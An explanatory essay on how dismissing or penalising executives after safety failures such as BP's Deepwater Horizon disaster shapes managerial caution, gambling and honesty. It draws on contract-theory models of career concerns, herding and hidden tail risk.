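# How punishing executives after safety failures affects organisational risk-taking

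## What does it mean to punish an executive, and which risks could it change?

A safety failure is an event in which an organisation's activity harms, or nearly harms, people, property or outside systems through a hazard the organisation had a duty to control. Examples include refinery fires and train crashes. After a serious failure, senior executives are often punished. They may lose their jobs or bonuses, and occasionally prosecutors bring charges. People who call for such punishment usually expect it to make the next failure less likely. In theory, the prospect of punishment may make managers more cautious, but it may also push those already in trouble to gamble, or teach managers to hide what went wrong.

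On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the sea until July. On 27 July BP announced in *Directorate Change* (2010) that its chief executive, Tony Hayward, would step down on 1 October "by mutual agreement" and that Robert Dudley, the director in charge of the clean-up, would replace him. But Canadian HR Reporter wrote that BP had "ousted" Hayward.

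Dudley took the job knowing that Hayward had lost it after an accident on one rig. That might have led him to spend more on inspections, avoid difficult wells, or pursue a big deal to repair the company's fortunes. He might also have concluded that Hayward's main mistake was talking to reporters.

### Four penalties

Dismissal is the most obvious penalty. Researchers call it forced turnover to distinguish it from retirement or a voluntary move. *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (2022) points out that boards rarely state that they fired anyone, so identifying a dismissal takes some work. Hayward's exit was softened in the usual way. He kept his seat on BP's board for two months after leaving the top job, and the company planned to nominate him as a director of TNK-BP, its Russian joint venture.

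Loss of pay covers withheld bonuses, cancelled shares and, at some firms, the recovery of money already paid. BP gave no 2010 bonus to Hayward or to Andy Inglis, who had run exploration and production, according to SBS's *BP blocks bonuses for executives*. Hayward's 2009 bonus had been $3.4 million, twice his salary (CNNMoney, 2011). He still left with a year's pay in lieu of notice (£1.045 million) and a claim on performance shares then worth about £1.5 million.

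The financial effect of public blame is harder to measure. DW reported that Hayward, after several remarks that were badly received in America, told reporters BP could not move on there with him as its face. Blame costs an executive money when it closes off other work. *Director Reputation Effects of Environmental and Social Failures* (2026) offers some evidence on company directors. Those who left after such failures were more likely than other directors to lose board seats, and few of them obtained new ones. Executives can recover, though. Hayward became chairman of the mining and trading group Glencore Xstrata in 2014.

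The fourth penalty is personal liability, which exposes the executive, rather than the company, to fines, damages, bans or prison. In BP's case, the company's penalty was far larger than any individual's. The company pleaded guilty to 14 criminal counts and a court sentenced it to pay $4 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*. Prosecutors also charged the two BP supervisors on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, with 11 counts each of seaman's manslaughter, which carried up to ten years in prison per count, the Department of Justice said at the time. None of those charges led to a conviction. By February 2016, a jury had acquitted Kaluza of his one remaining charge, and Vidrine had pleaded guilty to a pollution offence under a deal for ten months' probation, according to Insurance Journal's *Jury Clears BP Manager of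 Clean Water Act Charge* (2016). Nobody had gone to jail, and prosecutors never charged anyone in the onshore chain of command for the well.

Directors whose only failing was poor oversight have faced even less legal risk. *Paying for Failure* (2025) notes that legal experts have long considered this risk limited because claims over failed oversight are hard to prove.

### The threat before and the punishment after

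Before a failure, each of these penalties is only a threat, but it applies to every manager who thinks they have something to lose from an accident. After a failure, it falls on particular people, some of whom no longer run anything. Hayward's departure could not change decisions he had already made. If it made BP safer, it did so through Dudley, either because he was a different sort of manager or because he revised his guess about how much he would lose from an accident. Executives at other oil companies may have revised theirs too.

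A researcher who compares a company before and after it removes its chief executive measures the combined effect of the new person, the new scrutiny and the cost of the accident. *A visit with BP's new CEO* (Elkind, 2011) reports that BP under Dudley had to find about $40 billion to pay for the disaster. That alone would have changed how anyone ran the company. The threat of dismissal is also hard to study because it operates mostly in firms where nobody loses a job. Researchers therefore have to estimate it, for instance by using a company's share returns and its chief executive's age and tenure to calculate how likely a dismissal was in a given year.

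### Strategic risk, tail risk and honesty

"Risk-taking" covers at least two things, which a manager who fears punishment might treat quite differently. Strategic risk is uncertainty about business results that a company openly chooses, for example by funding research, making acquisitions or launching new products. Shareholders can see it and often want more of it. Tail risk is a small probability of a very large loss, and it is often invisible until the loss happens. Safety measures address tail risk. Inspections, training and a large enough crew all cost money this year, and their benefit is that a disaster doesn't happen.

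Honest reporting means that managers pass on bad news, both the warning signs before a failure and the facts after one. It isn't a kind of risk, but it belongs beside the other two because owners and regulators can't judge either of them without it.

Suppose the manager of a small bus company has had a poor year and fears for her job. She drops a plan for an airport route because it might lose money. She also has the brakes inspected less often, because this saves money and no passenger will notice. When a driver mentions that his brakes felt soft on a hill, she deals with it privately and writes nothing down. Her buses are now more dangerous than a year ago and the owners know less about them, although anyone reading the accounts would call her cautious.

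BP changed in a different combination after Hayward, taking more strategic risk but also, at least on paper, more care over safety. Two days before Dudley took over, BP (2010) announced that he would set up a safety division with authority to intervene in all of the company's technical activities. He also told staff that all bonuses for the last quarter of 2010 would depend solely on safety goals. Then in January 2011 he agreed an alliance with the Russian state oil company Rosneft to explore some 125,000 square kilometres of Arctic seabed, which BP (2011) described as "groundbreaking".

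We cannot confidently attribute either change to what happened to Hayward. BP needed new oil reserves because it was selling existing ones to pay for the spill, and Arctic drilling has its own tail risks. The deal collapsed within the year because a group of Russian billionaires blocked it, and ExxonMobil took BP's place (Karadelis, 2011, *ExxonMobil succeeds BP to Russian Arctic deal*).

Tail risk is also easy to measure badly. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the presidential commission's chapter on BP's record before the spill, notes that the company's injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In the same decade, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP's managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, which means avoiding injuries such as slips and sprains, but had neglected process safety, which includes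 hazard analysis and equipment upkeep. BP had aimed for budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005 at a refinery where much of the equipment was in disrepair.

Executive pay followed a similar pattern. Six weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, Process Engineering's *BP reward scheme misses the point* (2010) reported that safety measures made up 15% of the criteria for BP directors' bonuses, against 70% for financial and operational targets. The safety figures BP cited included injury frequency. That rate improved steadily until the blowout, so a researcher who used it to judge BP's safety would have concluded that the company was getting safer.

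The spill raised questions about honesty at both ends of the hierarchy. BP told the public that 5,000 barrels a day were leaking, but government and independent scientists later put the flow at more than 60,000. In its guilty plea, the company admitted that a senior executive had manipulated internal estimates and withheld contrary data from Congress, although a jury later acquitted the executive, David Rainey, of downplaying the figures. A few weeks before the explosion, 46% of the crew members surveyed on the rig thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Punishing executives is supposed to improve the flow of bad news, but the survey suggests that people on the rig also feared punishment, on a much smaller scale, for reporting it.

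### Hidden choices and capped losses

Economists have standard explanations for why a manager might take risks that other people would refuse. These come largely from contract theory, the study of how agreements handle conflicting interests. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016) introduces the field for general readers.

Moral hazard is the problem that a manager's choices are partly hidden from the owners or the public who bear the consequences. The term comes from insurance, where a driver with full cover may park less carefully and the insurer can't watch. Similarly, BP's directors in London could not watch the cementing of a well in the Gulf of Mexico. The commission found that people working on the well had made a series of decisions that saved time and money for BP and its contractors, without fully appreciating the risks. Deterrence is limited in such cases because the fear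 of punishment can discourage a manager from taking a known risk, but it does much less about a danger that nobody has noticed, except by giving people a reason to look.

Limited liability means that, by law or in practice, a person or firm cannot lose more than a fixed amount, however large the harm. For example, a hypothetical company worth $1 billion runs a plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the owners can lose only their $1 billion, so their own expected loss is $1 million a year. Maintenance that removed the danger for $3 million a year would cost less than the expected harm it prevented, but more than it would be expected to save the shareholders.

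BP was rich enough to pay for its accident, so the cap hardly protected its owners, but it did protect its executives. Hayward's 2009 bonus of $3.4 million was less than 0.01% of $40 billion.

An executive can lose the job as well as a bonus. The dismissal cutoff is the level of results, or of perceived ability, below which the board replaces the manager. Boards seldom write it down, so managers have to guess where it is. A manager's stake in the job, which economists call continuation value, is the value of the future pay and standing he or she would get by staying. Hayward earned $5.1 million in salary and bonus for 2009. If he had expected five more years at that rate, his stake would have been about $25 million, before counting prestige and influence. An executive a few months from retirement has a small stake, even if the salary is high.

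A dismissed manager loses this stake, less whatever he or she can find elsewhere, which depends partly on the reason for the dismissal. Schepker followed 88 dismissed executives for a doctoral dissertation and found that their prospects at listed companies were worse when the board had removed them for personal conduct or for breaching their duties to the company.

The threat's deterrent force is then roughly the stake multiplied by how much a choice increases the chance of dismissal. Take the $25 million stake and the one-in-a-thousand accident, and assume that the accident would certainly end the manager's career. Skipping the maintenance gives the manager an expected loss of $25,000 a year. The threat is too weak if the $3 million saved raises the annual bonus by more than that, and doubling the stake would raise the expected loss only to $50,000. Real managers don't calculate like this,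 and many would be horrified at the idea of killing someone. But the calculation shows how a severe penalty can look small before an accident, when it is unlikely to be imposed.

### Dismissal for poor results and dismissal for a safety failure

When BP announced Hayward's exit, the Oppenheimer analyst Fadel Gheit told Herron, of Dow Jones Newswires, that it had "nothing to do with (Hayward's) business judgment" and was a matter of political convenience. In announcing the exit, BP's chairman praised Hayward's success in driving the company's performance. Most dismissed chief executives, by contrast, lose their jobs after profits or the share price disappoint for a while and the board's opinion of them falls below the level needed to keep them.

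The two kinds of dismissal can have opposite effects on how careful managers are about safety. A manager who fears removal for weak profits has a reason to put off maintenance, as the bus manager did, while one who fears removal after an explosion has a reason to pay for it. Findings about how executives behave under threat of dismissal are therefore of little use unless we know which kind they feared.

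Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, reviewed two leading management journals and found that company performance was the most studied cause of chief executive dismissal. Their database covers 4,141 departures from large, medium-sized and some smaller American companies. They classed 870 as dismissals for job performance and 153 as dismissals for personal issues, such as harassment or cheating on expenses. They have no category for safety failures, so a chief executive dismissed after a refinery explosion would most likely be counted under job performance, along with hundreds dismissed for poor profits.

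Researchers disagree about which executives were dismissed. Gentry and colleagues compared their coding with three earlier datasets and found disagreement in 10% to 25% of the overlapping cases. One common rule treats a departure as voluntary if the executive stays on the board. A dataset using that rule did not count the head of the telecoms company Avaya as dismissed, who left amid falling profits but remained chairman for two months. The rule could also have classed Hayward's departure as voluntary, because he stayed on as a BP director for two more months.

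A smaller body of work examines what follows a failure. In *Toxic Chief Executive Officers*, Lel (2025) studied companies that faced enforcement by the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency and found that their chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs and had fewer opportunities to serve as directors elsewhere. Even this evidence is only partly about safety failures, since the agency can act over a breached permit as well as a disaster.

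## Why would the threat of dismissal make a manager more cautious?

A board deciding whether to keep its chief executive can't observe ability, so it has to infer it from results, which also depend on luck. The manager knows this and can choose projects accordingly. Managers care how present results affect others' beliefs about their ability, because those beliefs affect their future jobs and pay. Economists call this motive "career concerns", and Bengt Holmström modelled the problem in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999).

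### How a board learns from results

At the start of the model, nobody knows how able the manager is, including the manager, and everyone shares the same estimate. Each year's result is the sum of the manager's ability, effort that nobody else can see, and luck. After each result, employers revise their estimate and set next year's pay equal to the output they now expect. Because they fixed this year's pay in advance, the only reward for a good year is a better reputation.

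They revise the estimate as follows, in the version given by Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, which fixed some mathematical slips in the original without changing its main results:

new belief = (h × old belief + hε × adjusted result) ÷ (h + hε)

The old belief is the employers' estimate of the manager's ability before the year's result, and h is its precision, or how sure they are of it. The precision of the result is hε, which is high when luck plays little part. The adjusted result is the result minus the effort that employers assume the manager put in. The new belief is the average of the old belief and the adjusted result, weighted by their precisions, so each extra unit of result raises it by hε ÷ (h + hε).

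Suppose a board rates a new manager's ability at 10 and the adjusted result is 7. If h (the precision of the board's earlier rating) and hε (the precision of the result) are both 1, the new rating is 8.5. For a manager with a longer record, h might be 3, and the same result would lower the rating only to 9.25. A board that replaces anyone it rates below 9 would therefore dismiss the new manager but keep the experienced one. Each result adds to h, so a single failure matters less as a career goes on, unless ability changes over time, so that the board can never be sure of it.

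Employers also allow for effort when they judge a manager's ability. If they expect a manager to work late, they deduct the benefit of the extra hours from the results, so working late doesn't make the manager look more able, but going home earlier makes the manager look less able. *The Masquerade Ball of the CEOs and the Mask of Excessive Risk* (Citci and Inci, 2012) describes the manager in this kind of model as trapped into doing what the market expects.

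### Avoiding the test

A good result would raise a manager's reputation and a bad one would lower it, but before the result is known, the expected change is zero. A project that depends on the manager's skill therefore adds risk to their reputation without improving it on average, so a manager who dislikes risk would rather not take it on. In Holmström's example, as Citci and Inci summarise it, such a manager avoids risky investments altogether because any of them might reveal low ability.

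*Managerial Incentives and Capital Management* (Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa, 1986) sets out a theory of how companies control investment, in which managers and their superiors can disagree about risk even if nobody is lazy. The remedy in the paper is a wage that rises when the manager's reputation improves but doesn't fall when it suffers. This insures the manager, but someone who shares in the successes and not the failures will want to invest too much. The company then has to ration capital, which may be why so many head offices require approval for large projects. Dismissal weakens the insurance because a guaranteed wage is worth little to a manager who has lost the job.

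This manager fears being exposed as less able, which isn't quite the same as fearing risk. Citci and Inci cite a model by Hermalin (1993) in which a manager protects their reputation by choosing the project with the most variable results. The board knows that the result will depend mostly on luck, so it barely changes its opinion of the manager. Both this argument and Holmström's assume that the board can see how risky a project is.

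### A worked example

Suppose a board rates its manager's ability at $10 million of annual profit and will replace anyone it rates below $9 million. It trusts this rating and the year's result equally (h = hε), so a result of $8 million would lower the rating to $9 million. The dismissal cutoff is therefore a result of $8 million.

The manager can choose a safe project that yields 10 for certain or a risky one that yields 20 or 2 with equal chance. The risky project averages 11, so shareholders with money spread over many companies would prefer it. But it carries a 50% chance of dismissal for the manager.

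Let s be the manager's share of profit and V the value to the manager of keeping the job. The safe project is worth 10s + V to the manager. The risky one is worth 11s + ½V, because the manager keeps the job only half the time. The manager therefore prefers the safe project if V is more than twice s.

A manager with a 1% share of profit would earn an extra $10,000 on average from the risky project, so with a 50% chance of dismissal, any stake above $20,000 is enough to make the manager reject it. If the stake were $1 million, the manager would accept the risky project only if it averaged more than $60 million, against the safe project's $10 million. This is true even if the manager doesn't dislike risk, because the manager loses the whole stake if the result is just below the cutoff but earns only a share of the profit if it is far above.

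In general, the threat of dismissal deters a manager only if the stake exceeds the manager's average gain divided by the added chance of dismissal. If the same $10,000 came from skipping maintenance, with the one-in-a-thousand chance of a career-ending accident described earlier, the stake would have to exceed $10 million. Our manager with $1 million at stake would therefore skip the maintenance, despite turning down the risky project.

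The example also assumes that choosing the safe project keeps the manager above the cutoff for dismissal. If even the safe project would leave the manager below it, the manager has a reason to gamble instead.

The board could recognise that the risky project was close to a coin toss and give the result less weight. If it gave a result of 2 less than about a seventh of the weight it gave its earlier opinion, its estimate would stay above 9 and the manager would keep their job. The caution in this example therefore arises partly because the board treats bad luck as bad management, or can't tell which projects involve a lot of luck.

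Managers should be less cautious when they have less to lose from being dismissed. *Motivating high-impact innovation* provides some evidence of this. It found more innovation between 1992 and 2009 at firms whose managers had golden parachutes, which are large payments promised to executives who lose their jobs.

### Who gains from a cautious manager

If the company in the example owes lenders $8 million, the safe project repays them in full and leaves shareholders $2 million. The risky project gives shareholders either $12 million or nothing, an average of $6 million, and gives lenders either $8 million or $2 million, an average of $5 million. Because of limited liability, the debt makes the gamble far more attractive to shareholders, mostly at the lenders' expense.

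A manager who fears dismissal picks relatively safe projects, which protects the company's lenders. Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt*, showed that concern for reputation can have this effect in general, even though shareholders do the hiring and firing. Shareholders may still benefit, because a company whose managers are known to be cautious can borrow more.

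Like the lenders, people living near a refinery get nothing extra in a good year and bear much of the loss in a disaster, so a manager's fear for his or her reputation could protect them too. But a lender's loss appears in the accounts as soon as the company fails to pay, while neighbours may live beside a growing hazard for years before an accident.

### Sharing the blame

In practice, boards compare their managers with others in the industry, which the discussion so far has left out. This comparison gives managers another way to be cautious.

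*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers may copy each other's investments and ignore their own private information. In the paper's model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which he is. Both receive private information about the project, but only a smart manager's information is useful. Smart managers also tend to receive the same information, so they tend to agree.

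Suppose the first manager invests and the second has private information that the project is bad. Assume also that half of all managers are smart, that two smart managers always agree, and that any other pair agrees half the time. Before anyone knew how the project turned out, employers who took both decisions at face value would put the chance that the second manager is smart at 60% if the two agreed and 33% if they disagreed. Sophisticated employers would realise that a second manager who agrees might be copying, and would leave their estimate at 50%. Because 50% is still better than 33%, the second manager invests.

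If two managers choose the same project and it fails, each can point out that smart managers sometimes make the same mistake. A manager who fails alone doesn't have this excuse. Moreno de Barreda (2011) sums up the idea as "share the blame" in lecture slides titled *Reputational Herding*.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that copying usually doesn't require smart managers to make similar errors, although Scharfstein and Stein had thought it did. The first manager's choice is evidence about the project, and a second manager who wants to look like a good forecaster may reasonably give it more weight than a private doubt. They also found that in a long enough line of such managers, copying is certain to begin eventually. From then on, managers learn nothing new from each other's decisions. If the tenth manager has by then noticed a crack in a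 pipe that the other nine missed, the eleventh won't learn of it from the tenth's decision.

Judging managers against their peers can also discourage improvements. In Zwiebel's (1995) model in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, most managers may refuse an innovation even when it offers better odds than the industry standard of reaching any given level of profit. For example, if bus companies all run diesel buses and diesel prices double, every manager has a bad year, and the owners can see that the price was to blame. If one manager had switched to electric buses and costs rose, the owners would have no similar company for comparison and would find it hard to tell whether the buses, the electricity price or the manager was at fault.

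The strength of this effect depends on the manager's ability, which Zwiebel's managers know but their employers don't. Average managers benefit from an accurate comparison because it would probably show that they are good enough to keep, while a less accurate one might put them below the cutoff by mistake. Very able managers are far enough above the cutoff to risk a less accurate comparison, and very weak ones may need one because an accurate comparison would reveal their weakness. Zwiebel therefore predicts that both groups innovate more than managers in the middle.

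### Does this caution make a company safer?

Holmström concluded that career motives can do good or harm, depending on how closely a manager's reputational interests align with the firm's interests. For safety, it also matters whether those reputational interests align with the public's interests.

The threat of dismissal makes a manager more cautious when a failure would come soon, be easy to see, and clearly be the manager's doing. Suppose a manager could save money by buying brakes from a new supplier with a patchy record. The first brake failure would be easy to trace to her decision. Because she fears for her job, she stays with the old supplier, and her passengers are safer.

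The same fear, which is the problem Zwiebel described, could lead her to reject new brakes that stop a bus in a shorter distance, because if anything went wrong she would have to explain why she hadn't used the same brakes as everyone else. But fear is not the only reason to refuse an innovation. Rasmusen (1992) argued that conservatism can be rational and profitable when estimates of an innovation's value are unreliable, since some ideas look good only because somebody overestimated them. Milbourn, Shockley and Thakor (2001), in *Managerial career concerns and investments in information*, modelled how career concerns can also lead managers to investigate projects too much before investing. Shareholders might regard the extra investigation as waste, but the public could well gain from it if it includes looking for hazards.

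Copying other companies is safe only if their practices are safe. Suppose every bus company in a region inspects brakes once a year, and twice a year would be much safer. A manager who inspects once a year can point to the others after a crash. If she inspected twice, her costs would be higher than theirs, and the crashes she prevented wouldn't appear in anyone's figures. A threat of dismissal that depends on comparison with rivals would then help keep the unsafe norm in place. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) describes a related problem, in which managers keep bad projects going to protect their reputations, then abandon them together when an industry-wide shock provides cover. A manager who behaved this way with a faulty product would delay withdrawing it until a rival's recall made withdrawal look normal.

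Hidden risks are an even harder problem. Holmström's model applies to any unseen action that improves this year's result, such as skipping maintenance. In the worked example, a manager who raised profit by $1 million this way would raise the board's estimate of his or her ability by $500,000, provided there was no accident. If the board came to expect all managers to skip maintenance, it would deduct the $1 million before judging anyone. A manager who paid for proper maintenance would then look less able than the rest, and his or her career would suffer, every year until an accident happened.

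Hirshleifer (1993), in *Managerial Reputation and Corporate Investment Decisions*, reviewed managers' incentives to improve short-term indicators of success, bring good news forward and put bad news off. Halac and Kremer (2018), in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, give the example of bankers who roll over bad loans because admitting the losses would hurt their reputations. In finance, selling insurance against disasters closely resembles skipping maintenance, in that it brings in steady premiums until the disaster happens. Di Maggio (2015) found that managers' reputations and their earnings from selling this insurance feed back on each other in a way that worsens the conflict of interest.

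The threat of dismissal might not make a manager cautious even if the board could see every risk. In Citci and Inci's model, the board fires a chief executive it comes to regard as below average, and it regards every new one as exactly average. Suppose an able chief executive produces 12, a weak one produces 8, and half are able. Without any added risk, the board can tell from the result which kind it has, so the chance of dismissal is 50%. If the chief executive takes a risk that has a 60% chance of subtracting 2 and a 40% chance of adding 2, a result of 10 could come from an able one with bad luck or a weak one with good luck. Bad luck is more common, so the board concludes that a chief executive who produces 10 is probably able and keeps them. It fires only a weak chief executive with bad luck, who produces 6, so the chance of dismissal falls to 30%. The company's average result also falls,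 from 10 to 9.6.

The board in this model correctly works out how much risk the chief executive will take, so Citci and Inci conclude that making risks more transparent may not stop managers from taking too many. But their result requires the gap between able and weak managers to be neither very large nor very small, and it applies to managers whose position is uncertain from the start. A manager comfortably above the cutoff has much less reason to take extra risk to disguise their ability.

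*Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* drops Holmström's assumption that managers know no more about their own ability than anyone else. In its model, managers know how able they are and can show confidence by choosing a risky project. If able managers are sufficiently more likely to have projects with good odds, a manager who takes the risk and fails ends up with a better reputation than one who played safe. Assuming that managers know their own ability may often be more realistic, since many chief executives have had decades to find out how good they are. But the model is about projects that investors might admire someone for attempting, and a board seems very unlikely to think better of a manager for skipping brake inspections.

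## Why would the threat of dismissal make a manager gamble?

The manager in the worked example turned down a risky project because the safe one kept the year's result above the dismissal cutoff of $8 million. Suppose that a big customer then goes bankrupt during the year, costing the company $4 million. The safe project would now bring the result to $6 million instead of $10 million, and the board would be certain to dismiss the manager.

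The manager then finds a gamble with an equal chance of making the year's result 20 or minus 10. It averages 5, so shareholders would prefer the safe project's 6. But a result of 20 would save the manager's job, while a result of minus 10 would lead to dismissal, as the safe project would anyway. If s is again the manager's share of profit and V the value of keeping the job, the safe project is worth 6s to the manager and the gamble is worth 5s + ½V. The manager gambles if V is more than twice s.

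Twice s was also the threshold before the loss, so a manager with a 1% share of profit and a stake above $20,000, who was too cautious then, is now reckless. With a stake of $1 million, the manager would take a gamble that gave a 50% chance of keeping the job, even if it cost the company almost $50 million on average.

These figures assume that the manager pays 1% of any loss, which few executives do. If limited liability stops the manager's share from falling below zero, the gamble is worth $100,000 in profit share alone, compared with $60,000 for the safe project. The manager would then take the gamble even if they didn't care about keeping the job.

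Economists call this gambling for resurrection, which means taking a risk that is bad on average because only a lucky outcome would save one's position. The gamble needn't be a coin toss. Our manager is only $2 million short of the cutoff, so a project with a 90% chance of making $8 million, which would save the job, and a 10% chance of losing $50 million would be more attractive, at least with $1 million at stake. The project averages only $2.2 million. Skipping maintenance is this type of gamble, with an almost certain modest gain and a small chance of catastrophe.

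Desperation can sometimes help shareholders. After the loss, the manager would accept the risky project he or she rejected earlier, which would now yield 16 or minus 2, an average of 7. Shareholders would be better off than with the safe project. But the manager would also accept the bad gamble if nothing better were available.

### Leaders who can't afford to stop a war

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied this logic to leaders at war. Citizens want to deter their leaders from starting foolish wars, but a head of state usually knows far more than they do about whether an intervention is wise, so they have to judge the leader by how the war turns out. The threat of removal after a defeat discourages leaders from starting such wars. But it also means that a leader who is already losing would be removed for making peace, and so continues a war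 that well-informed citizens would end.

Citizens who judge leaders by outcomes will also remove some who made the best possible decision in a hard case but were unlucky. Downs and Rocke treat this as harmful to both sides, since the country may lose an effective leader. A company's board has an advantage over voters because it can investigate what its managers knew, but it will rarely learn everything.

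But gambling doesn't depend on this ignorance. In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) built a model in which everyone has the same information and leaders care only about staying in office. A leader stays if more than half of a group of supporters approve, and each supporter is more likely to approve if a war goes well. A slightly better result hardly matters to a leader who is sure to fall or sure to survive, but it matters a great deal to one whose survival is uncertain.

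For example, suppose there are 200 supporters and the outcome of the war is rated from 0 to 1. Under Goemans and Fey's formula, a leader who can settle for 0.45 has a 24% chance of staying in office. A 50-50 gamble between 0.35 and 0.55 has the same average outcome but raises that chance to 39%. A leader who can settle for 0.55 has a 76% chance of staying, and a 50-50 gamble between 0.45 and 0.65 would reduce it to 61%. The first leader therefore gambles and the second makes peace, even though they have the same preferences.

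Their main case is Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare during the First World War. They argue that Germany's leaders were desperate for a good enough peace and knew the campaign would probably bring the United States into the war. In the model, supporters can't credibly promise to keep a leader who does badly. A board can't credibly promise this to a manager either, so seeing the gamble won't prevent it unless the board can also stop it in time.

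Goemans and Fey assume that losing office is equally bad for a leader however badly the war ends. The same assumption appears in Game Theory 101's *Gambling for Resurrection*, a short introduction to the idea. The assumption is strong because some defeated leaders face exile or prison while others retire comfortably.

### When a manager can hide the gamble

A manager can neglect safety for years without anyone noticing. *Risking Other People's Money* (DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi, 2014) models managers who can secretly raise short-term profit by exposing the company to a small chance of disaster. Its motivating example is the 2008 financial crisis, when firms such as AIG and Lehman Brothers lost heavily on risky trades that their investors could neither monitor nor understand.

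In the model, the gamble raises profit by ρ a year, but disaster then strikes at a rate of δ a year and destroys the business. The manager's share of extra profit is λ, and w is the manager's stake in the job, meaning the value of everything the manager can expect to receive under the contract. Gambling therefore earns the manager λρ a year, at the price of a yearly chance δ of losing w. The manager gambles when

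λρ > δw, or equivalently when w < λρ ÷ δ

In DeMarzo and colleagues' example, λ is 1, ρ is 2 and δ is 5%, so the threshold is 40. Gambling would gain the manager 2 a year. A manager with a stake of 50 would lose 2.5 a year on average by gambling, and so stays careful, while a manager with a stake of 30 would lose only 1.5, and so gambles. The business would be worth 100 if there were no conflict of interest, so a 5% yearly chance of destroying it means an average loss of 5 a year, which is more than the 2 in extra profit.

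The $10 million threshold in the earlier maintenance example follows from the same rule. Because δ is in the denominator, a rarer disaster requires a larger stake to deter the manager. If the disaster rate in DeMarzo and colleagues' example were 2.5% instead of 5%, the threshold would double to 80. This makes deterrence harder in industries whose worst accidents happen once in a generation.

### Why owners let the stake fall

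If gambling starts below 40, owners can't prevent it by keeping every manager's stake above 40, because they also need the stake to make the manager work. The manager in the model can shirk or divert money as well as gamble, and the owners see only the profit that the manager reports. If the manager gains λ for every dollar of profit lost to shirking or diversion, the contract has to cut the stake by at least λ for every dollar by which profit falls short of expectations. Otherwise the manager would gain by shirking. The contract adds the same amount to the stake for every dollar above expectations.

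With λ equal to 1, if a manager with a stake of 50 falls 12 short of expected profit, the stake drops to 38 and the manager starts to gamble. The manager may have worked hard and been unlucky, but the owners can't tell. Such a shortfall wouldn't be extraordinary in the example, where profit averages 10 a year with a standard deviation of 8. The owners start paying cash only when the stake exceeds 56, so even a manager who has just earned a payout is only 16 above the gambling threshold. If the stake reaches zero, the owners end the contract and liquidate the business for 50.

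A manager can therefore gamble even when rational owners have written the best contract available. If the gamble succeeds, profits push the stake back above 40, the manager becomes careful again, and the accounts for that period show a recovery.

Owners can reduce the danger by deferring more of the manager's pay. If extra effort becomes steadily harder for the manager, they may also weaken the link between profit and pay, because a smaller λ makes gambling less rewarding, though the manager will then make less effort. Once the stake is so low that the manager will gamble anyway, weakening the link no longer helps, and DeMarzo and colleagues expect it to jump back up. A company that did this would give its strongest profit incentives to some of the managers most likely to be gambling with its survival.

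In the one-year version of the model, using ordinary pay to keep a manager from gambling can be expensive. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of earning $10 million and otherwise earns nothing. A hidden gamble raises the chance of success to 60% but adds a 1% chance of a disaster costing $200 million. On average, the gamble adds $1 million in earnings and $2 million in disaster losses.

Suppose also that the manager could divert profit and keep 20% of it. To make honesty worthwhile, the owners have to pay at least $2 million more for a profitable year than for a year with no profit. The gamble gives the manager a further 10% chance of that $2 million, which is worth $200,000. For a 1% chance of losing everything to outweigh this, the manager must receive $20 million even in a year with no profit. But the safe project earns only $5 million on average. The owners would do better to pay $2 million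 for success and nothing otherwise, and accept the gamble. That would leave them $2.8 million a year on average.

The owners can't stop the manager from being tempted to gamble by adjusting one payment at a time. In the lecture *Risking Other People's Money (1)*, Vikander describes how raising either payment leads the owners to raise the other. If they reward the manager for a year without profit, the manager is tempted to divert profit and report none. The owners then have to raise the reward for reporting profit, which makes gambling attractive again.

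### Paying managers whose firms survive

DeMarzo and colleagues suggest a bonus for managers whose firms survive a disaster that everyone can observe, such as an earthquake or a financial crisis. An oil company that goes a year without a spill may have been careful or lucky, so rewarding it for a clean year is expensive and partly pointless. A building still standing after an earthquake is much better evidence that its builder was careful.

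In the one-year example, the owners could promise the manager $20 million if the firm survives a crisis. They would pay this only 1% of the time, at an average cost of $200,000. Including the usual reward for profit, the manager would receive $1.2 million on average, the same as the owners would have paid a gambling manager, and would choose the safe project. Vikander (2022), in *Risking Other People's Money (2)*, explains why this costs so much less. Making zero profit is a good result in a disastrous year but a bad one in a good year. Owners who reward it only in the disastrous year don't encourage managers to hide profits in the good ones.

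The owners could also pay the bonus in put options on other firms in the industry, which become valuable if those firms' share prices collapse. The manager could collect only if their own firm was still sound. DeMarzo and colleagues note that the manager would then profit from ruining competitors.

In the version that runs for many years, the bonus raises a surviving manager's stake back to the threshold of 40, which is just enough to deter a gamble. A manager with a stake of 30 would receive a bonus of 10, and would lose the full 40 if a gamble ended in disaster. A manager with a stake of 45 needs no bonus.

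This fails when the manager's stake, w, is very low, because w includes the value of the bonus. Suppose poor results have reduced the stake to 5. With a 5% yearly chance of a crisis, a promise to raise the stake to 40 is worth an average of 1.75 a year, about a third of the current stake. To keep the total at 5, the owners would have to take away other prospects, and the stake would shrink by more than 1 in a year with average results and no crisis. The manager would soon lose the job, and the owners would have to liquidate a viable business. If they instead paid the bonus on top, the stake would rise above 5, weakening the threat that made the manager work. Below some level of w, the owners do better to withdraw the bonus and accept the gambling.

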